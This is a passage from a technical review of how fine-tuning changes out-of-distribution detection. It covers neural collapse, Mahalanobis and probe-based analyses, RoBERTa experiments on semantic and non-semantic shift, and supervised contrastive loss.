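The contrastive loss has a gradient of the same form, with other images in place of the class weights. For vectors of length 1, the gradient of a query's own loss is $\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k}(q_k - t_k)\,z_k$, where $z_k$ is view $k$'s vector, $q_k$ is its share of the softmax, and $t_k$ is 1 for the partner view and 0 for the others. In a batch of 1,024 images, the sum has 2,047 terms, enough to push the query in any direction.

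### Why the other directions change anyway

Fine-tuning can also change the other 503 directions, because it adjusts the encoder's weights and the same weights produce all 512 features. Suppose an earlier layer computes two quantities, $u$ and $v$, and the final layer outputs a class feature $u$ and a style feature $u+v$. The loss depends only on the class feature. If a training step raises $u$ by 0.1, the style feature also rises by 0.1, even though no gradient reached it directly.

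In general, a small step on image $x$ changes the features of another image $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta h(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')\, J(x)^\top\, \nabla_h\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the encoder's weights. The gradient on the right lies in the nine class directions, but the 512-by-512 matrix in front of it can rotate it into any of the others. Nothing in the formula requires $x'$ to be a familiar image.

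The nine directions don't stay fixed either, because the class weights change during training. A new classification layer usually starts with random weights, so the first steps can distort the features in arbitrary directions. Most training recipes also use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight only supports style information, cross-entropy does nothing to counteract this shrinkage. It follows from the gradient that the loss doesn't protect style information, but we need experiments to measure how much of it disappears.

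### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined classifiers that kept training long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They used seven image datasets and three families of network, and trained for 300 or 350 epochs. Four patterns appeared together, which they named neural collapse:

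- Within-class variation shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. The cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Ten such means span nine dimensions. If collapse were complete, every training image would map to one of ten points, and there would be no variation in the other 503 directions.

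To measure within-class variation against between-class variation, Papyan and colleagues computed

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that ignores directions with no variation. Suppose two classes have means of −3 and 3 on one axis and a within-class standard deviation of 1. Then $\Sigma_W = 1$, $\Sigma_B = 9$ and NC1 is 0.056. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.00056.

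Because NC1 uses a pseudoinverse, it ignores variation along the style axis when every class has the same average style. A low NC1 therefore doesn't prove that the style information that detectors use is gone. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a ratio that counts variation in every direction. This ratio is the average squared distance of examples from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Adding a style axis with a standard deviation of 2 to the two-class example raises this ratio from 0.11 to 0.56 but leaves NC1 at 0.056.

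Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recount a theoretical explanation for collapse in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). If the features could take any values, and the training objective added a size penalty to cross-entropy, only collapse would minimise the objective. Variation that doesn't help to classify would increase the penalty without reducing the cross-entropy. A real encoder can't give each image arbitrary feature values, so the result describes a tendency.

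Papyan and colleagues saw collapse continue well after training accuracy had passed 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet). *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that signs of collapse appear before that stage and develop gradually. A short fine-tuning run may therefore cause partial collapse. A contrastive loss that uses class labels can also shrink within-class variation.

Hui and colleagues found that features collapse for training images but not for test images. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, within-class variation fell on the test images and rose on the training images. The difference between training and test features can mislead a Mahalanobis detector, which estimates the normal spread from training features. If those have collapsed further than the features of new images, new images from familiar classes will look too far from their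 class centres.

Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapse destroys useful detail. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, saved copies during training, and then fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight classes. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy. This makes sense, because the encoder has to change before it can separate a ship and a truck that it maps to the same point. The result makes the loss of contrastive detail plausible but doesn't measure it, because the experiment measured classification and all the networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy.

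### Collapse can help or hurt a detector

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that across the layers of one network, VGG17, stronger collapse was associated with better OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse transfer of features to new classes (−0.60). The detection result is the opposite of what one might expect if collapse removes detail.

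They then built networks with two parts. A penalty on crowded features discouraged collapse in the encoder, and two extra layers with fixed weights, the projector, encouraged it. The networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the energy score had to reject images from eight other datasets. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse:

| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
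| VGG17, two-part | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, two-part | Projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| VGG17, ordinary | Whole network | 0.766 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, two-part | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, two-part | Projector | 0.341 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | Whole network | 1.110 | 97.4% | 49.4% |

Within each two-part network, the more collapsed part detects better and transfers worse. The ordinary networks don't fit this pattern. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the two-part encoder, yet it accepts more OOD images. Changing the projector's depth caused a similar mismatch. One layer gave an NC1 of 0.375 and an FPR95 of 87.4%, while two layers gave 0.393 and 65.1%. Something besides NC1 must account for much of the improvement. Even the best version accepted about 65% of the OOD images. None of these networks had contrastive pre-training.

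Collapse can help a detector by increasing an OOD input's distance from each class relative to the class's spread. If two classes are centred at −3 and 3 on an axis, each with a spread of 1, an OOD input at 0 is three spreads from either centre. If the spread shrinks to 0.1 and the input stays at 0, it is thirty spreads away. But because the weights are shared, training can move the input too, and tighter clusters wouldn't help if the input fell inside one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 that learned to classify only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs were much the same as for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

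Some detectors rely on the helpful case. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) scores how close an input's features lie to the class weight vectors. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this score separated familiar images from SVHN house numbers early in training, so the method doesn't need complete collapse. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) controls where OOD features lie by fine-tuning on example OOD images and pushing their features into directions at right angles to the class weights, which ordinary cross-entropy ignores. This requires a collection of OOD images and may work less well on kinds the collection lacks.

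The harmful case appears when all the training images share a trait that the labels don't record. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers classifiers trained on a single domain, such as medical scans or satellite photographs. If every training image is a medical scan, knowing that an image is a scan doesn't help to choose between the labels. The paper proves that, under ideal compression, the features hold no information about the domain, so a detector that relies on them can't recognise an image from outside it. Like Yang and colleagues' proof of label blindness, the argument makes a strong assumption about compression and uses Fano's inequality to cover partial loss of information.

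The effect also depends on the score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image datasets. Scores that use class centres or decision boundaries did better on more collapsed features, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the feature distribution did better on less collapsed ones. The researchers also trained a model to shortlist detectors using only measurements of a network's collapse. Using the best detector on each shortlist, instead of always using the strongest single detector, reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55–80%. But a user without OOD examples wouldn't know which detector on the shortlist was best.

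*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, compressed the features and made the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors based on the network's outputs got worse by more than detectors based on the geometry of its features. Among models at least as accurate as the standard network, detection worsened only slightly as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.08. Only the classification layer of the contrastively pre-trained models was trained with labels, so the study doesn't test the effect of full fine-tuning on them.

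### A worked example: the style axis

A small invented example shows how fine-tuning can weaken a signal without removing it. Suppose one direction in feature space records visual style. Familiar photographs have a spread of 1 along it, and a cartoon lies 4 units from their centre. The same direction also carries noise with a spread of 0.5, perhaps from lighting or cropping. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the cartoon's normalised distance is

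$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} = 3.58.$$

Now suppose fine-tuning shrinks the style signal tenfold and leaves the noise unchanged. The photographs' style spread falls to 0.1 and the cartoon's distance to 0.4:

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2}} = 0.78.$$

If the photographs follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.96 accepts 95% of them. The cartoon lay well outside that threshold before fine-tuning, but afterwards about 43% of the photographs lay further from the centre than the cartoon.

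Without the noise, shrinking would not change the Mahalanobis distance. It would be 4/1 = 4 before fine-tuning and 0.4/0.1 = 4 afterwards, because the spread it is divided by shrinks by the same factor. Smaller within-class variation therefore harms a Mahalanobis detector only when the useful signal shrinks more than the rest of the variation along the same direction.

The detector's own formula can add something that acts like noise. With limited data, the smallest variances are hard to estimate, so many detectors blend the measured covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses the common form

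$$\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I,$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The second term gives every direction a share of the average variance. Take the noiseless example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average variance of 1. Before fine-tuning, the style variance is 1 and the distance is 4. Afterwards, the measured variance of 0.01 becomes 0.109, and the distance drops to 1.21.

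Ordinary Euclidean distance does not rescale the axes this way, so a detector that uses it loses signal when the style axis shrinks. The style axis contributes 16 to the cartoon's squared distance from the centre before fine-tuning and only 0.16 afterwards. If the class directions keep their size, they will largely determine which neighbours are nearest.

### Lost, weakened or unused information

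A detector may get worse after fine-tuning for one of three reasons. The information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs may be gone. It may survive only in earlier layers or in weak directions of the final features. Or it may survive at full strength in the final features, but the score doesn't use it properly.

A supervised probe can tell these cases apart. The probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish the features of ID examples from those of OOD examples, then scored by its AUROC on examples it hasn't seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a linear version and calls it an Oracle, because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector wouldn't have. On four ImageNet networks, even this probe couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but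 a linear probe can't establish that, because a nonlinear boundary can sometimes separate groups that a linear one can't. A poor linear result should prompt a second test with a nonlinear probe.

Showing that fine-tuning is responsible requires running the probe on the same layers before and after it. If the probe worked on the final features before fine-tuning and is near 50% afterwards, the earlier layers should be tested too. If the probe still works on those, the later layers discarded the information. Failure at every layer suggests that the information is gone. Hui and colleagues have preliminary evidence that earlier layers keep more of it. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least.

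A weakened signal gives an intermediate result. In the style example, if cartoons vary around their own centre as much as photographs do, the best possible AUROC along that axis falls from 99% to 71%. If the signal shrinks without any noise, the probe can compensate with a larger weight, and its AUROC stays the same. In practice, when the direction is very faint, the features need to be rescaled, or training may stop before the probe learns a large enough weight.

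If the probe still does well on the final features but the detector doesn't, the problem is in how the score uses those features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this by limiting the Mahalanobis score to the 32 to 256 directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the score and the probe. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The sharp improvement in Sehwag and colleagues' detector had the same limitation, because it relied on a few OOD examples.

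Balachandran found this pattern in 19 test settings with documents, text and images. A supervised probe reached AUROCs of 87–100%, and no unsupervised detector matched it. When the unfamiliar class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, for instance, the unsupervised detectors scored 51–60% and the probe scored 88.2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe used 77 measurements of how the features respond when parts of the network are switched off, while some of the detectors used the features themselves.

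A mistake in the test can produce the same pattern. In one of Balachandran's document tests, the detector's AUROC was 32.6% and the probe's was 100%. Office memos, the class meant to be unfamiliar, were in both the training data and the detector's reference set, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%. The reference data therefore needs checking before anyone attributes a low AUROC to the score or the fine-tuning.

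### High confidence far from the training data

Cho and colleagues also claim that a fine-tuned model often assigns high confidence to OOD inputs, citing *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). That paper concerns networks built from linear operations and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

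Suppose an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $s$. It moves outwards in a straight line and eventually stays in one region, because there are only finitely many. After that, the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate. If two logits grow as $0.3s$ and $0.1s$, the gap is $0.2s$, so the confidence is 88% at $s=10$ and 99.995% at $s=50$. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this, since the gap keeps growing.

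The reason is that softmax doesn't measure the distance to the training data, which is also the reason Lee and colleagues gave for preferring features to logits. Hein and colleagues offer radial basis function networks as a contrast, since the outputs of these networks do depend on the distance to stored points. Far from all of those points, the networks' confidence becomes nearly equal across classes.

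The theorem only weakly supports the claim about fine-tuning. It covers any ReLU classifier that meets the condition, including a linear layer on frozen contrastive features, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Hein and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

Higher confidence on OOD inputs doesn't necessarily make detection worse either. Suppose a familiar image has logits of 4, 1 and 0, an unfamiliar one has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and further training doubles them all. The unfamiliar image's confidence rises from 67% to 87%, and the familiar image's from 94% to 99.7%. The gap halves, but the familiar image still scores higher, so this pair contributes as much to AUROC as before.

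## Which unfamiliar inputs become harder to detect, and which easier

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the same detector on a language model before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning made one kind of unfamiliar text much harder to detect and another kind much easier.

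### One detector, before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million parameters that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. Their features for each text were the final layer's output for a marker at the start, which usually serves as a summary of the whole text. They scored new texts by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, once with the pre-trained weights and once after up to five epochs of cross-entropy training on the ID labels. The architecture, texts and formula stayed the same, so any change in detection comes from fine-tuning.

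They built eight pairs of ID and OOD data. Four have non-semantic shift, meaning that both datasets in a pair use the same two labels but their texts come from different sources. SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews. Twitter contains toxic and harmless tweets, and Jigsaw contains toxic and harmless comments from Wikipedia discussions. Each dataset serves once as the ID data and once as the OOD data.

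The other four pairs have semantic shift. Here the OOD texts come from the same collection as the ID texts but belong to classes that the training labels leave out. Two of the collections hold news (News Category and AGNews), and two hold requests to a dialogue system (ROSTD and CLINC). The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts, averaged over five random seeds:

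| ID data | OOD data | Pre-trained features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01% | 91.28% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.54% | 47.78% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.40% | 88.49% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.65% | 96.25% |
| **Average, non-semantic shift** | | **29.90%** | **80.95%** |
| News Category | Other topics | 90.14% | 58.16% |
| AGNews | Other topics | 87.64% | 64.06% |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 31.33% | 1.06% |
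| CLINC | Other requests | 73.30% | 12.26% |
| **Average, semantic shift** | | **70.68%** | **33.89%** |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four non-semantic pairs and better in all four semantic pairs. The average over all eight pairs almost hides this difference because it looks like a mild loss, rising from 50.29% to 57.42% (higher is worse).

The first row is the most extreme. FPR95 rises from 0.01% to 91.28%, so of the 25,000 reviews in IMDB's test set, the detector accepts two or three before fine-tuning and about 22,800 after. A detector that scored texts at random would accept 95%. AUROC falls less sharply, from 99.99% to 69.86%, so the fine-tuned features still contain some information about the difference, but too little to be useful at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar reviews.

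Fine-tuning does less damage when IMDB is the ID data and SST-2 is the OOD data, with AUROC still at 90.87% afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on both which texts the network trained on and how far apart the two datasets are.

The pattern is the same when a nearest-neighbour score replaces Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning, average FPR95 rose from 28.67% to 80.99% under non-semantic shift and fell from 63.92% to 32.84% under semantic shift. Scores computed from the fine-tuned network's logits did worse than either the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on the fine-tuned features. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 88.94% under non-semantic shift and 56.89% under semantic shift, and the energy score gave similar results.

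### Text length and the number of classes

Much of the non-semantic shift in these tests is a difference in length. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) and IMDB reviews 230. Tweets average 17 and the Wikipedia comments 68. In the semantic pairs, the average lengths of ID and OOD texts never differ by more than two tokens. A program that only counted tokens might detect IMDB reviews quite well, so the 0.01% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model detects subtle differences in style.

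Chen and colleagues also paired datasets from different tasks, so that subject, style and labels all changed at once, and the results support the same conclusion. Posts in 20 Newsgroups average 289 tokens, while the six OOD sets paired with it average between 10 and 48. The pre-trained detector accepted 0.01% of those OOD texts. With SST-2 as the ID data, five of the six OOD sets were much closer in length to the ID texts, and the detector accepted 35.79% of the OOD texts. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 15.75% for 20 Newsgroups and 48.82% for SST-2. It made the OOD texts harder to detect even though they belong to unfamiliar classes, probably because so much besides the class had changed.

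The pairs also differ in their number of classes: all four non-semantic tasks have two labels, while the semantic ones have 5, 4, 12 and 150, in the order of the table. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient pushes a text's features along a single direction in RoBERTa-base's 768-dimensional feature space. With 150 classes it can push along as many as 149, so training encourages the model to maintain many more distinctions. The two semantic tasks with the fewest labels, AGNews and News Category, still had an FPR95 of about 60% after fine-tuning, while the two with the most had 12% or less. News articles and dialogue requests differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the number of classes matters. Still, the design can't fully separate the effect of the kind of shift from that of having only two labels.

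### Sentence length and word order

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general linguistic information that the labels don't require. To check, they saved copies of the network during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained two probes on the features of each copy, one to predict sentence length and the other to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property determines whether a film review is positive. They trained each probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

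As fine-tuning went on, the network became more accurate on SST-2's test reviews, but both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on the other datasets with non-semantic shift.

These quantities all change with training time, so anything else that drifts steadily during fine-tuning would show the same correlation. For instance, the class clusters tighten, which could change AUROC without any loss of information about length. The probes also used their own sentences rather than film reviews, so they don't show which cue the detector had relied on. A more direct test would compare SST-2 with IMDB excerpts of about 19 tokens. If the pre-trained detector lost most of its advantage on those, length was probably the main cue.

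### Three attempts to protect the features

Changing the training gives better evidence about cause than watching it. If fine-tuning harms detection by distorting the pre-trained features, methods that limit the distortion should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- RecAdam, an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their pre-trained values during fine-tuning.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the classification layer, so that this layer can adapt before the encoder has moved far.
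- Linear probing before fine-tuning, which trains the classification layer alone on frozen features and only then releases the encoder.

The second and third methods address the distortion caused by the classification layer's random start. Average FPR95, with the Mahalanobis score throughout, came out as follows:

| Training | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained features) | 29.90% | 70.68% |
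| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.95% | 33.89% |
| RecAdam | 78.39% | 33.13% |
| Faster classification layer | 76.18% | 31.63% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.26% | 41.59% |

All three methods reduced the harm, as expected if the explanation is correct. Ordinary fine-tuning had added 51 points to FPR95 under non-semantic shift. RecAdam reversed about 5% of that increase, training the classification layer faster reversed 9%, and linear probing before fine-tuning reversed 41%. Even with linear probing, FPR95 was still twice its value on the pre-trained features.

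Linear probing before fine-tuning also made semantic shift harder to detect, by almost eight points. This may be because the encoder changes less when the classification layer already works, and so learns less about the classes. The other two methods slightly improved detection of both kinds of shift, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other. Probing these three networks would strengthen the causal case by showing whether the network that best recognised foreign reviews also kept the most information about length and word order.

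Because none of the three performed nearly as well as the pre-trained features, Chen and colleagues turned to GNOME, a score that combines distances computed with the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks.

### How much depends on the pre-training

In pre-training, RoBERTa learns to predict hidden words from the rest of a text. This training isn't contrastive, because its loss doesn't directly push the features of different texts apart. The study therefore supports the general idea that training on labels weakens features the network learned without them, but it doesn't show that contrastive features are especially vulnerable. Keshtmand and colleagues found that MoCo did better on far-OOD than on near-OOD images, which fits the same pattern, though they compared separately trained networks. Cho and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison with contrastively pre-trained image networks when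 they tested masked contrastive learning.

The size of the loss depends on how good the features were to begin with. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on BERT-base, an older language model of the same size, and on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. These are the averages for non-semantic shift:

| Network | Pre-trained features | Fine-tuned features | Increase in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
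| RoBERTa-base | 29.90% | 80.95% | 51.05 points |
| BERT-base | 60.61% | 85.05% | 24.44 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.72% | 83.33% | 24.61 points |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 31 points to four. RoBERTa-base lost the most because it had started out best, and choosing a pre-trained model carefully brought little benefit after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base to more varied pre-training text. RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base, so size alone didn't help. Under semantic shift, all three networks improved with fine-tuning and ended between 33% and 35%.

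How much fine-tuning improves detection under semantic shift depends partly on which outputs are used as the pre-trained features. When Chen and colleagues averaged the outputs for all tokens in the first and last layers, instead of using the start marker, the pre-trained detector's FPR95 under semantic shift fell from 70.68% to 47.54%. This cut the fine-tuned features' advantage from 37 points to 14. The start marker is probably a poor summary of the input until fine-tuning makes the classifier depend on it. Under non-semantic shift, averaging raised the pre-trained detector's FPR95 only to 36.00%, so the fine-tuned features were still 45 points worse.

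### Accuracy is a poor guide for image classifiers

In the SST-2 experiment, the classifier became more accurate while its detector got worse. This conflicts with the common belief that more accurate image classifiers also detect OOD inputs better. Several earlier studies found such a link, but they compared networks with different architectures, and most used only a few simple scores.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipes. The recipes include the original one, adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network), many kinds of image alteration, contrastive pre-training and longer modern schedules. The eight OOD datasets ranged from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

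Among networks up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Most of the networks well below that level had undergone adversarial training, which gives up some accuracy for resistance to tampering. Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, as described earlier. Over all 56 networks the correlation was 0.04, so accuracy barely predicted detection.

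Higher accuracy explains part of the initial rise. Krumpl and colleagues computed AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. With maximum softmax probability, the averages were 90.72% and 67.70%. The second is lower because networks tend to assign low confidence to images they misclassify, which makes those images hard to distinguish from OOD images. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by accuracy, so an increase in accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise it from 85.2% to 86.1% if nothing else changed.

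For the nearest-neighbour score the two figures were 89.13% and 83.96%, so the same increase in accuracy would add only 0.2 points. For GRAM, a detector that checks how activations vary together in many layers, the figures were 89.67% and 89.66%, so it would gain nothing. Higher accuracy therefore directly improves detection only slightly, and a recipe that changes the features can easily cancel that gain.

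The match between network and detector mattered more. When Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes, the category of OOD data accounted for 34% and the combination of network and detector for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Detectors such as ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, did best or nearly best on networks trained with the original recipe but less well on others, probably because their designers had developed them on networks of the first kind. A new detector's published score may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a network trained differently.

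Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with vision transformers fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. They trained both kinds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They tested 22 scores and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID images in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. They measured how many errors the system makes on the inputs it accepts, as it accepts more of them in order of confidence, so their results don't convert into AUROC.

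On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near-OOD images. On the middle and far groups, the leading scores included the distance to the nearest decision boundary and the angle between an image's features and the class means. On the fine-tuned transformers, no family of scores dominated the near group. On the more distant groups, the best scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary.

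If a fine-tuned network keeps some of its pre-trained knowledge in directions that cross-entropy doesn't directly shape, a score computed outside the main directions may detect it. The transformers had also collapsed much less than VGG-13. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far the class weight vectors were from alignment with the class means, where zero is perfect alignment. VGG-13 averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 on the four datasets, and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the transformers retain remnants of pre-training, but call this interpretation exploratory. The two groups differ in architecture as well as pre-training, and the comparison isn't between the same network before and after fine-tuning.

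Accuracy didn't explain which scores worked on which network. A network's collapse correlated with its best scores at 0.37 to 0.70 across the study's four groups of networks, and still at 0.32 to 0.59 after the researchers controlled for performance on in-distribution data. But measuring collapse isn't yet a reliable way to choose a detector for a fine-tuned model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's shortlists worked well when they carried them over from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, but on fine-tuned transformers the shortlists did no better than random ones of the same length.

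Neither image study isolates the kind of shift that caused the damage in text. Krumpl and colleagues tested only OOD images from unfamiliar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used OOD datasets such as house numbers, scenes and textures, in which class and appearance change together, and did not test full fine-tuning of encoders pre-trained without labels. The two studies show that measuring accuracy doesn't replace testing detection, but they don't show whether fine-tuning makes a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a cartoon dog, harder or easier to detect.

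### When fine-tuning helps and when it hurts

A simple model shows how one process can produce both of the results in text. Take an OOD input's distance from the nearest class centre, in units of the ID data's spread, and split it into two parts. Let $c$ be the part along the directions that separate the training classes and $s$ the part along all other directions. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies $c$ by a factor $a > 1$, because the classes tighten and move apart, and multiplies $s$ by a factor $b < 1$, because signals in the other directions sink into noise. The distance then changes from $\sqrt{c^2 + s^2}$ to $\sqrt{a^2c^2 + b^2s^2}$, and it grows only if

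$$(a^2 - 1)\,c^2 > (1 - b^2)\,s^2 .$$

With the invented values $a = 2$ and $b = 0.2$, the input becomes easier to detect if $s$ is less than about 1.77 times $c$. Three examples show the possible outcomes:

| OOD input | $c$ | $s$ | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class, same source | 1.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.01 |
| Known class, new source | 0.5 | 4 | 4.03 | 1.28 |
| New class, new source | 1.5 | 4 | 4.27 | 3.10 |

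The third input belongs to an unfamiliar class, but fine-tuning still brings it closer to the training data, as happened in the tests that paired datasets from different tasks. Whether a shift is semantic is therefore only a rough guide to whether fine-tuning makes it easier to detect. That depends on how much of the difference from the training data lies along directions that help separate the training labels. Changing the labels can change those directions. If the toxicity labels had also recorded whether a comment came from Twitter or Wikipedia, the training objective would have favored sharpening the difference in source rather than reducing it.

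The model overestimates how easy new classes are to detect, because nothing guarantees that $a$ exceeds 1 for them. A new class can still end up inside a familiar cluster, as dogs did in the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The fine-tuned AGNews detector still accepted 64% of articles on unfamiliar topics, perhaps partly because learning four broad labels hardly required it to keep those topics apart from the familiar ones.

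Under the full-spectrum convention of *OpenOOD v1.5*, accepting an IMDB review would be the right decision, and a classifier trained on SST-2 may well label it correctly. Chen and colleagues treat acceptance as an error because accuracy tends to drop sharply under non-semantic shift, and rejecting such inputs is safer when mistakes have serious consequences. A system's owner can check whether accuracy drops by measuring it on labelled examples from the new source. If the classifier is about as accurate there as on its own test data, there is little reason to reject those inputs, and the high FPR95 does no harm.

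## Using class labels inside the contrastive loss

Cross-entropy compares each image with a set of class weight vectors. Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead compares images with one another, as in contrastive pre-training, and uses the labels to decide which images count as matching. It replaces the cross-entropy stage for the encoder. Whether this avoids the damage described so far depends on what happens to images that share a label.

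### Which pairs attract and which repel

For a query view $i$, let $P(i)$ be the set of other views in the batch with the same label. The SupCon loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

If $P(i)$ holds only the query's own second view, this is the SimCLR loss.

For example, a batch might contain four images (a black dog, a spotted dog and two ships), each altered twice to give eight views. These views form 28 pairs. Four pairs join two views of the same image, eight join different images of the same class, and sixteen join a dog with a ship. SimCLR treats only the first four pairs as matching. SupCon treats the first twelve as matching and only the dog–ship pairs as mismatched.

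A matching pair doesn't always attract, however. As in the label-free loss, the force between the query and view $k$ is proportional to $q_k - t_k$, the view's share of the softmax minus its target share. In SupCon the target is $1/|P(i)|$ for every matching view and 0 for the rest. Suppose the query is a view of the black dog and $\tau = 0.2$. A negative number in the last two columns means attraction, and a positive one repulsion:

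| Other view | Views | Similarity | Share $q_k$ | SimCLR, $q_k - t_k$ | SupCon, $q_k - t_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same black dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.744 | −0.256 | 0.411 |
| Spotted dog | 2 | 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.101 | −0.233 |
| Ships | 4 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

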